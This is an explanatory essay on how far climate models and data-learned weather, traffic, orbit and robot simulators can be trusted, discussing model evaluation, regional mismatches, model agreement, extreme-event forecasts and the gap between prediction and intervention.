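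Natural swings in the climate affect any 37-year trend, so a sound model could fail such a test by chance. Giving less weight to a model that fails can therefore be more reasonable than discarding it.

A critic could object that scientists looked for faults in these models because they disliked the answer, and that examining only surprising results closely tends to confirm existing beliefs. The 1981–2017 comparison partly answers this objection, since a model that warmed too little would also fail it. The evidence against very high sensitivity also came largely from other sources. The objection still has some merit, because the surprising results prompted the extra tests.

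Keeping the hot models for rainfall can also exaggerate the projected changes, because these models warm too much. Suppose rainfall in a region falls by 4 per cent for every degree of global warming. A model that warms by 5°C when it should warm by 4°C will project a fall of 20 per cent instead of 16, even if it gets the change per degree right. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists recommended comparing models at the same level of global warming instead of in the same year. A hot model may then be adequate for estimating rainfall in a world 3°C warmer, but not for estimating when the world will reach 3°C.

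Researchers again disagree about which models project too much warming. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, reported in August on researchers who graded the models in a new way and concluded that the discarded ones had been accurate. They expect existing policies to lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. One new grading method is weak grounds for reversing a judgment that several kinds of evidence supported, but the dispute illustrates Parker's earlier point that there are often several reasonable measures of a model's past performance, and they can rank different models highest.

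### Whether a region will become wetter or drier

Regional rainfall depends on global warming, on where winds carry moisture, on mountains and coasts, and on storms much smaller than a grid box. Models agree about it much less than about temperature. On its maps, the IPCC counts a change as robust in a given place if at least 80 per cent of models agree on its direction and at least 66 per cent show a change larger than natural variability. Temperature meets this standard in many places, but Parker notes that rainfall and humidity meet it far less often.

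Models also have a mixed record on past trends. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce observed changes. They get the rise in the atmosphere's total moisture right, and broadly the increase in the intensity of extreme rain when averaged over the globe. They also show the growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, but most simulations underestimate the increase. They miss the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951 and its effect on European rainfall. *Regional Climate Change* (2024), a review by Shaw and others, also lists changes in monsoon rainfall among the failures.

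Good global results from climate models can hide errors in dry regions. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and in the models the moisture near the ground in arid regions rises at close to that rate. In observations, it has not risen on average. Someone using the models to estimate future fire danger in such a region would start with air that is too moist.

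Evaluators sometimes lack a reliable record to compare the models with. *Tropical precipitation response to anthropogenic climate change in recent decades* compares trends in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, with those in a dataset based on satellites and rain gauges. The two agree about much of the Pacific, but ERA5 has stronger wetting and drying trends, and they differ over East Asia and Africa. If a model matches only one record there, evaluators can't tell from the comparison whether the model is wrong.

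Planners need more local detail than global models provide, so researchers "downscale" the results. One method finds a statistical relationship between conditions in a global model's large grid boxes and past local weather, and assumes it will continue to hold. That assumption could fail, much as the Australian rivers' response to rain changed during a long drought. Another method runs a finer regional model inside a global one, which supplies the conditions at its edges. If the global model misplaces the storm track, the regional model will simulate detailed rainfall from misplaced storms.

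A global model may be adequate for identifying regions at risk of drought, particularly where the cause is well understood. But the evidence seldom supports using its figure for one valley to size a reservoir.

### Winds, currents and sudden shifts

Models and observations differ most clearly in the tropical Pacific. Trade winds normally push warm surface water west, while cold water wells up in the east. Air rises over the warm side and sinks over the cool side, forming a loop called the Walker circulation. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the east more than the west, which weakens the loop. But the observed temperature difference has grown since 1979, and the loop has strengthened in recent decades.

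Natural variability is large in the Pacific, so Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend with 495 individual simulations, which differ partly because of that variability. Only one simulation had a trend as large as the average across the 200 versions of an observational dataset, and only 20 exceeded even the version with the lowest trend.

Simpson and colleagues warn that people who examine many variables will find some mismatches by chance, and that mismatches are easier to publish than successes. If researchers examined 100 unrelated trends with sound models, they would expect about four mismatches as extreme as 20 in 495, but the chance of finding at least one as extreme as 1 in 495 would be about 18 per cent. The strength of the Pacific evidence therefore depends on which observed figure is right. These probabilities are only rough guides because the simulations come from related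 models.

Models match the long-term rise in global temperature but warm the tropical Pacific too much, so they must warm some other region too little. Simpson and colleagues found that the world has warmed more since 1979 than the models would predict from the small rise observed in the eastern Pacific. The models' accuracy on global temperature may therefore depend partly on errors that cancel.

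Researchers have proposed several causes. *Diagnosing Biases in Tropical Atlantic-Pacific Multi-Decadal Teleconnections Across CMIP6 and E3SM Models* (2025) finds that the models misrepresent how warming in the tropical Atlantic affects the Pacific. In observations, a warm Atlantic goes with a cooler eastern Pacific, but in the models both oceans warm. Other work points to the Southern Ocean, where the sea surface cooled slightly while the models simulated warming. The effects may reach far beyond the tropics. According to *Observed circulation trends in boreal summer linked to two spatially distinct teleconnection patterns* (2025), CMIP6 models get both the pattern and the size of recent summer circulation trends wrong, possibly because they simulate too weak a connection between the tropical Pacific and the northern atmosphere.

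According to slides by Shaw (2026), climate models also do not capture the increase in western European heatwaves between 1979 and 2020, which was 3.5 to 4 times the global average warming.

Models get some questions about circulation right. They reproduced the shift of the southern jet stream toward the pole as the ozone layer thinned, and the pause in that shift as the ozone began to recover. Some apparent failures have turned out to be mistakes in how models were compared with observations. Researchers once thought that cold extremes were increasing in northern winters, contrary to the models, until others accounted for changes in which places had data. Simpson and colleagues classify 10 of the 27 trends they list as successes, 7 as partial successes, 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain.

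In *The other climate crisis*, Shaw and Stevens (2025) offer a deeper explanation for the mismatches. Climate models rest on the assumption that small-scale processes, such as storm clouds, can be represented by averages that depend on large-scale conditions. But in the tropics, large patterns can grow out of instabilities at small and intermediate scales. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* explains that current models don't include this kind of growth. Shaw and Stevens compare the accumulating mismatches to the anomalies that precede a crisis in a science, such as those in classical physics before quantum theory.

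They also say it is unclear whether the mismatches will last. Simpson and colleagues, who include Shaw, list causes that would be less serious for the models, such as errors in the pollution data that modellers feed into them. In 2026 researchers were still trying to separate these causes, and *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy* (Shaw and Kang, 2026) proposed doing so with models ranging from simple to complex. Calling the mismatches a crisis seems premature, but they are already a good reason not to use the models alone to predict regional circulation. Shaw and Stevens do not think the mismatches weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the prediction of global warming rests on well-understood physics and has already succeeded.

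Abrupt shifts are even harder to test. Scientists worry, for example, that the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward could collapse, though in 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that this would not happen before 2100. Models of such a collapse can't be tested directly because scientists have measured the currents continuously only since 2004, and no collapse has occurred in that time. Scientists can check whether models reproduce the sudden climate changes of the last ice age, but the ice sheets and the ocean were very different then. More recently, models implied a decline in Antarctic sea ice, but the ice slowly expanded for decades and then suddenly shrank. Even a model that had the long-term direction right would have misled someone planning for those decades.

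### What agreement among models shows

In 2011 Parker argued that agreement among nearly all climate models justifies high confidence in a result only if the models are reliable on that kind of question, which is often hard to show.

A theorem about voting makes the condition precise. Suppose 11 models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority is then right 92 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is wrong 75 per cent of the time, and adding more such models makes a wrong majority more likely. Eleven is a realistic number because modelling groups share code and ideas, so by some estimates a few dozen climate models amount to only about a dozen independent ones.

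Parker has since pointed out that agreement is also evidence about reliability. The table gives the results for 11 independent models:

| Chance that each model is right | Chance that at least 10 of 11 agree | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | over 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | under 1% |

When climate models repeatedly agree almost unanimously, their answers are almost certainly not as random as coin tosses. But models that are almost always wrong would agree just as often as models that are almost always right, so scientists need another reason to rule out a shared bias.

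The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks scientists usually have reason to trust agreement among climate models. Modellers build on accepted physics and examine their models closely, so he expects them to notice any type of question on which the models are systematically wrong. Scientists did notice the models' error in the tropical Pacific, but only after decades of observations. Before then, agreement among the models would have been a poor guide to the direction of change there.

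Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, argues that agreement among climate models can help to confirm the causal core they share, in which greenhouse gases warm the planet. She thinks it does so if the models all reproduce the observed warming and the many assumptions on which they differ have some independent support. This is compatible with Parker's caution, because confirming that greenhouse gases cause warming does not confirm every result on which the models agree. Eric Winsberg asks instead whether the models jointly rule out rival explanations, and stresses that other kinds of evidence help to do this.

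### Projections as possibilities

If a spread of models can't be trusted to give probabilities, one response is to claim less. Joel Katzav and Gregor Betz hold that climate models at most show what may happen. For a moderately high emission path, the IPCC's 2013 report projected 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming by the end of the century. On the possibilist view, this means only that scientists can't rule out warming in that range, not that 2.2°C is more probable than 3.1°C or that 3.5°C is impossible. Betz also distinguishes possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know from those that nobody has yet refuted.

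This caution suits regional questions better than global ones. Critics say the view understates what scientists know about global warming, because physics and observations make some values in the range more credible than others. They also say it gives decision makers too little to act on.

For regional circulation, the models may not even cover the possible outcomes well. The observed trend in the tropical Pacific lay at or beyond the edge of the range produced by nearly all the simulations. Katzav and Betz can reply that they never claimed the list of possibilities was complete, but people who plan only for simulated futures may overlook the one that happens.

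Climate scientists also use models to build "storylines", each of which describes one possible future in detail without estimating its probability. They might simulate the storm behind a past flood in a warmer climate and find that it would have dropped 40 per cent more rain. A city can use that result to check whether its drains would cope, even if nobody knows how likely such a storm will be.

### Leaving "model-land"

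In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. Researchers can calculate exact probabilities and optimal decisions there, and it is easy to make the mistake of presenting these as facts about the real world. Thompson and Smith describe two ways out. One is to test the model repeatedly against outcomes that were not used to build it, as weather forecasters do. The other is expert judgment about how far the model can be wrong, which is usually the only option for projections of a climate that nobody has observed.

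The IPCC uses judgment of this kind when it gives a range covering 90 per cent of the fitted curve only a 66 per cent chance of being right. If the real uncertainty also follows a bell curve with the same centre, this lower confidence implies that it is about 1.7 times as wide as the spread of the models. The 90 per cent range for the 2013 projection would then be about 0.8 to 3.7°C instead of 1.4 to 3.1°C. The factor of 1.7 does not come from the models, and Parker notes that one could ask why the IPCC lowers its confidence by one category instead of two.

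Expert judgment can fail, as it did at Chicken Creek, where experienced modellers shared a wrong assumption. But leaving the models' spread unadjusted is also a judgment, and the tropical Pacific is a reason to doubt it. If experts adjust the spread openly, other people can at least dispute the adjustment.

### Do small errors in the equations matter?

Leonard Smith had already taken part in a more technical dispute about the same worry. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Smith argued that a tiny error in the equations can do the same, even when forecasters allow for uncertainty about the starting conditions.

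Their example is a fish population x, measured as a share of the largest possible one. A modeller believes that next year's population is:

4x(1 − x)

The true formula is slightly different:

0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × 3.2x(1 − 2x² + x³)

From the same starting value, the model's result and the true value never differ by more than 0.005 after one year. Starting from 0.3, for instance, the model gives 0.840 and the true value is 0.837. After ten years, the model gives 0.04 and the true value is 0.35.

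The modeller could start with a range of populations and calculate probabilities instead of one forecast. Frigg and colleagues showed that these probabilities can also become badly wrong within a few years, and that a bookmaker who used them to set odds could go bankrupt. Better measurements of the fish would not help, because the error is in the formula. Supporters of the argument call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and Smith used the argument to criticise the British government's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for changes on a 25-kilometre grid up to the 2080s. They did not deny that greenhouse gases are warming the world.

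Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that this is an argument by analogy, and that it applies to climate projections only if they resemble the fish forecast in the relevant ways. Climate scientists usually want an average over decades, not the state of the system in a particular year. Global temperature is also constrained, unlike the fish, because a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which limits how far a small error in the equations can push the average. In 2019 Winsberg, with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas, added that the mathematics behind the hawkmoth effect does not show that such sensitivity to small errors is common.

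Winsberg and his co-authors seem right that one example can't establish a general limit on climate models. Even crude models from the 1970s often came close on global warming, which supports their view. But their reply is much less reassuring about probabilities for a small region, which depend on winds and currents, because models have since missed trends in both. These failures may not be due to the hawkmoth effect, since some of the models' errors are probably not small, but the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on local probabilities.

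### The next generation

CMIP7, the round of simulations that will inform the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report, is under way. More than 30 modelling centres are expected to contribute, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. The system for publishing the results was ready on 4 June (CMIP, 2026). Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reports that groups made their first runs in the spring, using seven new emission scenarios, and that initial results should appear later in the year.

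Modellers lowered the emissions in the highest scenario, so the new projections may look milder even without better models. That scenario gives about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6°C for the highest one in CMIP6, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time in four generations* (2026). Finding out whether the models themselves respond less strongly will require comparing warming with forcing, as Hausfather and colleagues did.

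Modellers have also prepared a common set of tests for quickly comparing CMIP7 models with observations, covering the oceans, ice, land, atmosphere and effects on people. The tests should expose gross errors early, but the problem of the hot models could recur if readers combine the results into one general ranking.

If a new generation of climate models agrees with the last, that would be some evidence that the old models' coarser grids and missing processes did not matter much. Agreement would not reveal errors common to both generations, so the tropical Pacific will be an important test. If the new models reproduce the observed cooling in the east, scientists will need to check that they simulate the right causes, because modellers already know the answer.

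## Simulators learned from data rather than built from physical laws

Climate modellers base most of a model on physics and tune some uncertain settings to match observations. A learned simulator gets nearly everything from data. Its builders choose a flexible formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula reproduces recorded changes. Some of the world's best weather forecasts now come from simulators that contain no equations for wind, heat or moisture.

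### How a learned weather model works

Researchers at the Chinese company Huawei published an early and influential example, Pangu-Weather, in 2023. It describes the atmosphere on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. At 13 heights above each point it stores the temperature, the humidity, two components of the wind and a measure of pressure, and it stores four more quantities at the surface. That makes 69 numbers for each of about a million points, or roughly 70 million for the whole atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the rule that such models follow as:

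x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and Δt is a fixed step, often 6 to 24 hours. NN is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers.

To train the network, a computer gives it the weather at one moment, such as noon on 1 March 1990, from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The network predicts the weather at noon the next day. The computer compares the prediction with ERA5 and shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over decades of weather, 39 years for Pangu-Weather.

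To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as input. A model with a 6-hour step makes a ten-day forecast in 40 passes through the network, and any error in one pass carries into the next. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and uses the longest step that fits each time, so a 31-hour forecast takes three passes (24 + 6 + 1) instead of 31.

Learned weather models still depend indirectly on physics, because ECMWF makes both ERA5 and each forecast's starting state by combining observations with a physics-based program. In May 2026 ECMWF changed that program. When its engineers tested their existing learned model on the new starting states, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. In Parker's terms, the model's circumstances had changed, and the engineers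 had to train it further on the new starting states.

### Learned forecasts in daily use

ECMWF has run its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as a regular service since 25 February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it outperformed the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and forecast ranges. A second version produced 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather, and ECMWF reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models. Its grid points were 31 kilometres apart, against 9 for the physics-based equivalent, so ECMWF still considered the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced both learned versions with successors that also forecast ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10 per cent smaller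 than those of the physics-based model.

The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. He found that the DeepMind model beat every other computer model on the track and strength of storms over the 2025 Atlantic season, though not for every storm. Google DeepMind (August 2026) reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

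Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, showed how much forecasters had come to rely on Google DeepMind's learned model. Physics-based models first predicted that the storm would head toward south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The National Hurricane Center had based its first forecasts largely on DeepMind's model, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. One storm proves little, as the center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, had pointed out the year before, but forecast scores from a whole season are better evidence.

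### Credentials lost and kept

The storm surge model SLOSH can be trusted partly because it uses Newton's laws, and a simulated shock wave partly because it uses the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Neither reason applies to Pangu-Weather. Nothing in its training requires the air entering a region to equal the air leaving plus the air accumulating there. ECMWF does impose a few limits on AIFS, such as that rainfall can't be negative, but these are a small part of what a physics-based program contains.

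Learned simulators also mostly lack approximations with a history of success. Neural networks' long record in other tasks, such as recognising images, is a poor reason to trust one that simulates the atmosphere. The modellers' physical judgment has less influence too. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert quoted in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), notes that most of the people who build these models are software engineers.

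The remaining evidence for trusting a learned simulator is its record of scored predictions, which is unusually easy to enlarge. A learned model produces a forecast in minutes, so evaluators can test it on thousands of past days, but they have to use days withheld from training. Pangu-Weather has about 260 million adjustable numbers, and a close match to the weather used to set them would mean as little as a perfect fit to ten points by a polynomial with ten coefficients.

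Hybrid models keep some of the physics. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google and elsewhere described in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), solves the usual equations for large-scale air flow on a grid. A neural network replaces the parameterisations, supplying the effects of clouds, rain, sunlight and heat radiation. The developers trained this network while it was connected to the flow equations, comparing forecasts of up to five days with ERA5, so it learned to work with the rest of the program. NeuralGCM's forecasts were competitive with ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts for up to 15 days. Given observed sea temperatures, it also followed the climate over several decades.

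A NeuralGCM user can therefore give a physical reason for trusting how the model moves air, but not for trusting its clouds, which are also the least trustworthy part of ordinary climate models. The neural network replaces formulas that were themselves simplified and tuned, so less physical justification is lost than it first appears. However, people can read a cloud formula and argue about whether it would hold in a warmer world, which is much harder to do with the network's 31 million parameters.

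### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A learned model's everyday scores may not show how it behaves in conditions it never trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing part of the historical record from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records.

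They used FourCastNet, a learned weather model, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Ordinary sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data after removing every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988. This removed roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then used each version to forecast 20 Category 5 storms, in which the pressure fell below 970.

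The versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated it. In the version trained without them, the forecast central pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. That version also forecast that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would weaken at first, but the storm's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. The third version did as well as the first, so the second failed because it lacked strong storms, not because it had less data.

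All the versions scored about the same on everyday global weather and on weak cyclones, so an evaluator with only those scores could not have identified the version that would miss a catastrophic hurricane. That version's output gave no warning either.

More encouragingly, when the researchers removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar ones in the other ocean. Strong winter storms at higher latitudes, which also have very low pressures, did not help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes draw theirs from condensing moisture. What the model learns therefore seems to carry over between places where the same processes operate. This is Jacquart's condition for extending a model, although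 nobody wrote the processes into this one.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the inward push of the pressure around a hurricane nearly equals the outward forces on the circling air, as it should. It does in ERA5, but in the forecasts, including those of the fully trained version, the balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. This gives an engineer a reason to doubt the forecast winds near the eye, though it may not matter to a forecaster who needs the storm's track, which the large-scale winds largely determine.

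### A dispute over record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real events instead of removing any. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a grid point broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although many came from the same heatwaves and storms.

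Most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics-based forecast, when all weather was counted. But HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this compared two different kinds of forecast. Many learned models are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes, while an HRES forecast is one possible outcome.

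Suppose the record high is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A forecast of 39°C, the average, has a squared error of 9 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 36, which averages 18. A learned model that minimises squared error will therefore forecast 39°C and will never forecast a record, even though a record has a 50 per cent chance. A single run of a physics-based model will forecast a record half the time.

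This explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger when records occurred. In the example, if the temperature reaches 42, the average forecast is wrong by 3 degrees, while a single run is wrong by 0 or 6, which gives a root-mean-square error of 4.2. If the two systems were otherwise equally good, the learned model should have had the smaller error. HRES must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid or a tendency to run warm.

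It is fairer to compare whole sets of forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based set for 2022 with sets from two learned systems, Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast and 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a record an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 per cent better than that of the physics-based set.

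Forecasting centres usually correct the physics-based set statistically before issuing it. The corrected set missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records, about as few as the learned systems. It still scored worse overall for extreme heat, because it gave too high a probability to records that didn't happen.

The study covers only heat in a single year. Its records are relative to 1979–2017, so if a system also trained on later years, its training data may already include temperatures as high. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke are testing learned systems of this kind and suspect that these will also have trouble extrapolating. The result of Sun's experiment is harder to attribute to the choice of forecast, because the versions trained with and without strong storms had the same training goal.

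The newer systems have mixed results on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast made the strongest winds too weak, while the physics-based set stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. ERA5 itself understates cyclone winds, and the researchers suspect that it still affects the models even after further training on better data. Google DeepMind reports leading accuracy for both intensity and track, so the results may depend on the version of the model and on how evaluators extract a storm's peak wind from the output.

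### Weather in a warmer world

Thomas Rackow and colleagues, in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024), started three learned weather models from states of simulated climates, including one 2.9°C warmer. The forecasts remained skilful. But in the warm climate two of the models drifted toward colder conditions, like those in their training data, and in a simulated pre-industrial climate two drifted warmer.

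A drift toward the present climate may be too small to spoil a five-day forecast, but over decades of simulated time it would accumulate and pull the simulation away from the warmer climate being studied. NeuralGCM keeps the flow equations but still has this difficulty, and Kochkov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

### The missing butterfly effect

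Small errors in a weather forecast's starting conditions grow, and the smallest grow fastest at first, in storm clouds. Each improvement in the precision of the starting conditions therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. Theory and simulation suggest that this butterfly effect makes it impossible to forecast the detailed weather much beyond two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, a model learned from data, reproduces the butterfly effect. They ran sets of forecasts with Pangu-Weather and with ICON, a physics-based model, from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew extremely fast for a few hours and then more slowly. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at almost the same modest rate as large differences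 do, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small.

The energy of the differences grew by a factor of about nine a day. If that held for errors of every size, cutting the errors in the starting conditions a thousandfold would cut their energy a millionfold and extend useful forecasts by about six days. Each further thousandfold cut would add another six days, without limit. An agency that used Pangu-Weather to decide how much to spend on better satellites would greatly overestimate how much those satellites could improve forecasts.

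With starting errors of today's size, Pangu-Weather behaved much as ICON did, except that its forecasts spread apart too little in the first day. So the same model can be adequate for forecasting next week's weather but inadequate for finding out how far ahead weather can be forecast at all. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would begin to dominate only if starting errors fell to 10 or 20 per cent of their current size.

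Selz and Craig returned to the question in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) with six learned models, including NeuralGCM and GenCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from rounding noise in the arithmetic, and for some models it depended on the type of processor used. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models pass errors from small scales to large ones but still miss the rapid early growth.

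Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the omission helps the models forecast well. They experimented with a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale motion. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on everything showed something like it, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. They suggest that errors in the small motions, which a physics-based model computes explicitly, quickly spread to the large ones, whereas a learned model absorbs the typical effect of the small motions without those errors.

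Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network alone gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network alone, tiny differences grew much faster, more like those in ICON, but the forecasts were skilful for only 2 days. The 1-hour network also needs 24 times as many passes, so its own errors have more chances to build up. But in the simple system, networks that learned only the slow variables still behaved much as before at the shortest step, so the number of passes is probably not the whole explanation.

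Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based program run backwards fails almost at once, because it would have to undo friction and mixing, and tiny errors grow very quickly. The network must be doing something other than simulating the physical process in reverse.

Here the less faithful model forecasts better, at least for the large weather patterns that forecasters usually score, which is the opposite of what a defender of the perfect model ideal would expect. This is a good reason to distinguish representational accuracy from adequacy, but it also makes some familiar signs of quality harder to interpret. Michael Brennan, the National Hurricane Center's director, cited the learned models' consistency from one run to the next as a reason for relying on them for Isaias. If a model understates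 how fast small differences grow, some of that consistency may be a fault.

### Predicting what will happen and what would happen if

Weather forecasters use simulators to predict something they don't affect, while other users want to know what would happen if they took some action. Two experiments by the computer scientist Keyon Vafa and his co-authors show how much these purposes can differ.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the network predicted the next turn, and the predicted turn was almost always legal. The network never received a map, and the researchers asked whether it had learned one from the directions.

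The researchers tested whether the network had an accurate internal map of the streets. Routes that have reached the same junction and have the same destination allow exactly the same continuations, so the network should treat them alike. It should also distinguish routes that have reached different junctions, because their possible continuations usually differ. The network often failed to do so, and when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others.

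The faults hardly showed on ordinary taxi routes, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets to force detours, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A network trained on random journeys instead of efficient ones handled detours much better, presumably because its data included more of the unusual places where a detour can leave a driver.

The second experiment, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), concerned planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is:

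F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further on examples of forces, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The formula they found made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

An astronomer can predict where Mars will be next month without the law of gravity, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly before anyone knew it. But an engineer who wants to know how a comet's path would change if she altered its speed has no reason to trust a network that has learned only the usual shapes of orbits. She can work it out from Newton's law, which also applies to cannonballs, tides and spacecraft. The network may still have learned something that the additional training failed to bring out.

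Prediction and intervention are two purposes in Parker's sense, and evidence that a model is adequate for one may be weak evidence that it is adequate for the other. Prediction depends on whether the future will resemble the situations in the record. For intervention, the record must also include what happens when someone acts, or the model must represent the causes correctly. The taxi data contained almost no closed streets, so they offered little evidence about the effects of closing one.

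Adding carbon dioxide to the air is also an intervention. Pangu-Weather doesn't include carbon dioxide among its 69 quantities, so users can't simulate the effect of adding more. A learned climate model could include it, but the reconstructed weather it would train on covers only a few decades, when carbon dioxide rose slowly along with much else. Physics-based models calculate the gas's warming effect from measurements of how it absorbs heat, which is a reason to prefer them for this question even where their daily forecasts are worse.

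### Video simulators for robots and cars

Engineers face the problem of intervention when they compare robot policies, the rules that say which action a robot takes in each situation. Each real trial takes time and can break things, so some engineers now use a video model. The model takes an image of the scene and the robot's next movements, and generates what the cameras would show afterwards. The policy then chooses another movement based on the generated images, and the process repeats until the task succeeds or fails.

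Julian Quevedo, Percy Liang and Sherry Yang evaluated robot policies in a learned simulator in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), with a second AI model judging from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated how well they did with actions like those in its training data and overestimated how well they did with unfamiliar ones. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well but was less accurate about what happened to the objects the arm touched.

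Errors in opposite directions are a problem for safety testing. Suppose a careful policy really succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a reckless one 40 per cent, but the simulator estimates 70 and 60. As with the stents, the ranking is still correct, but an engineer who requires a success rate of 55 per cent will approve both policies.

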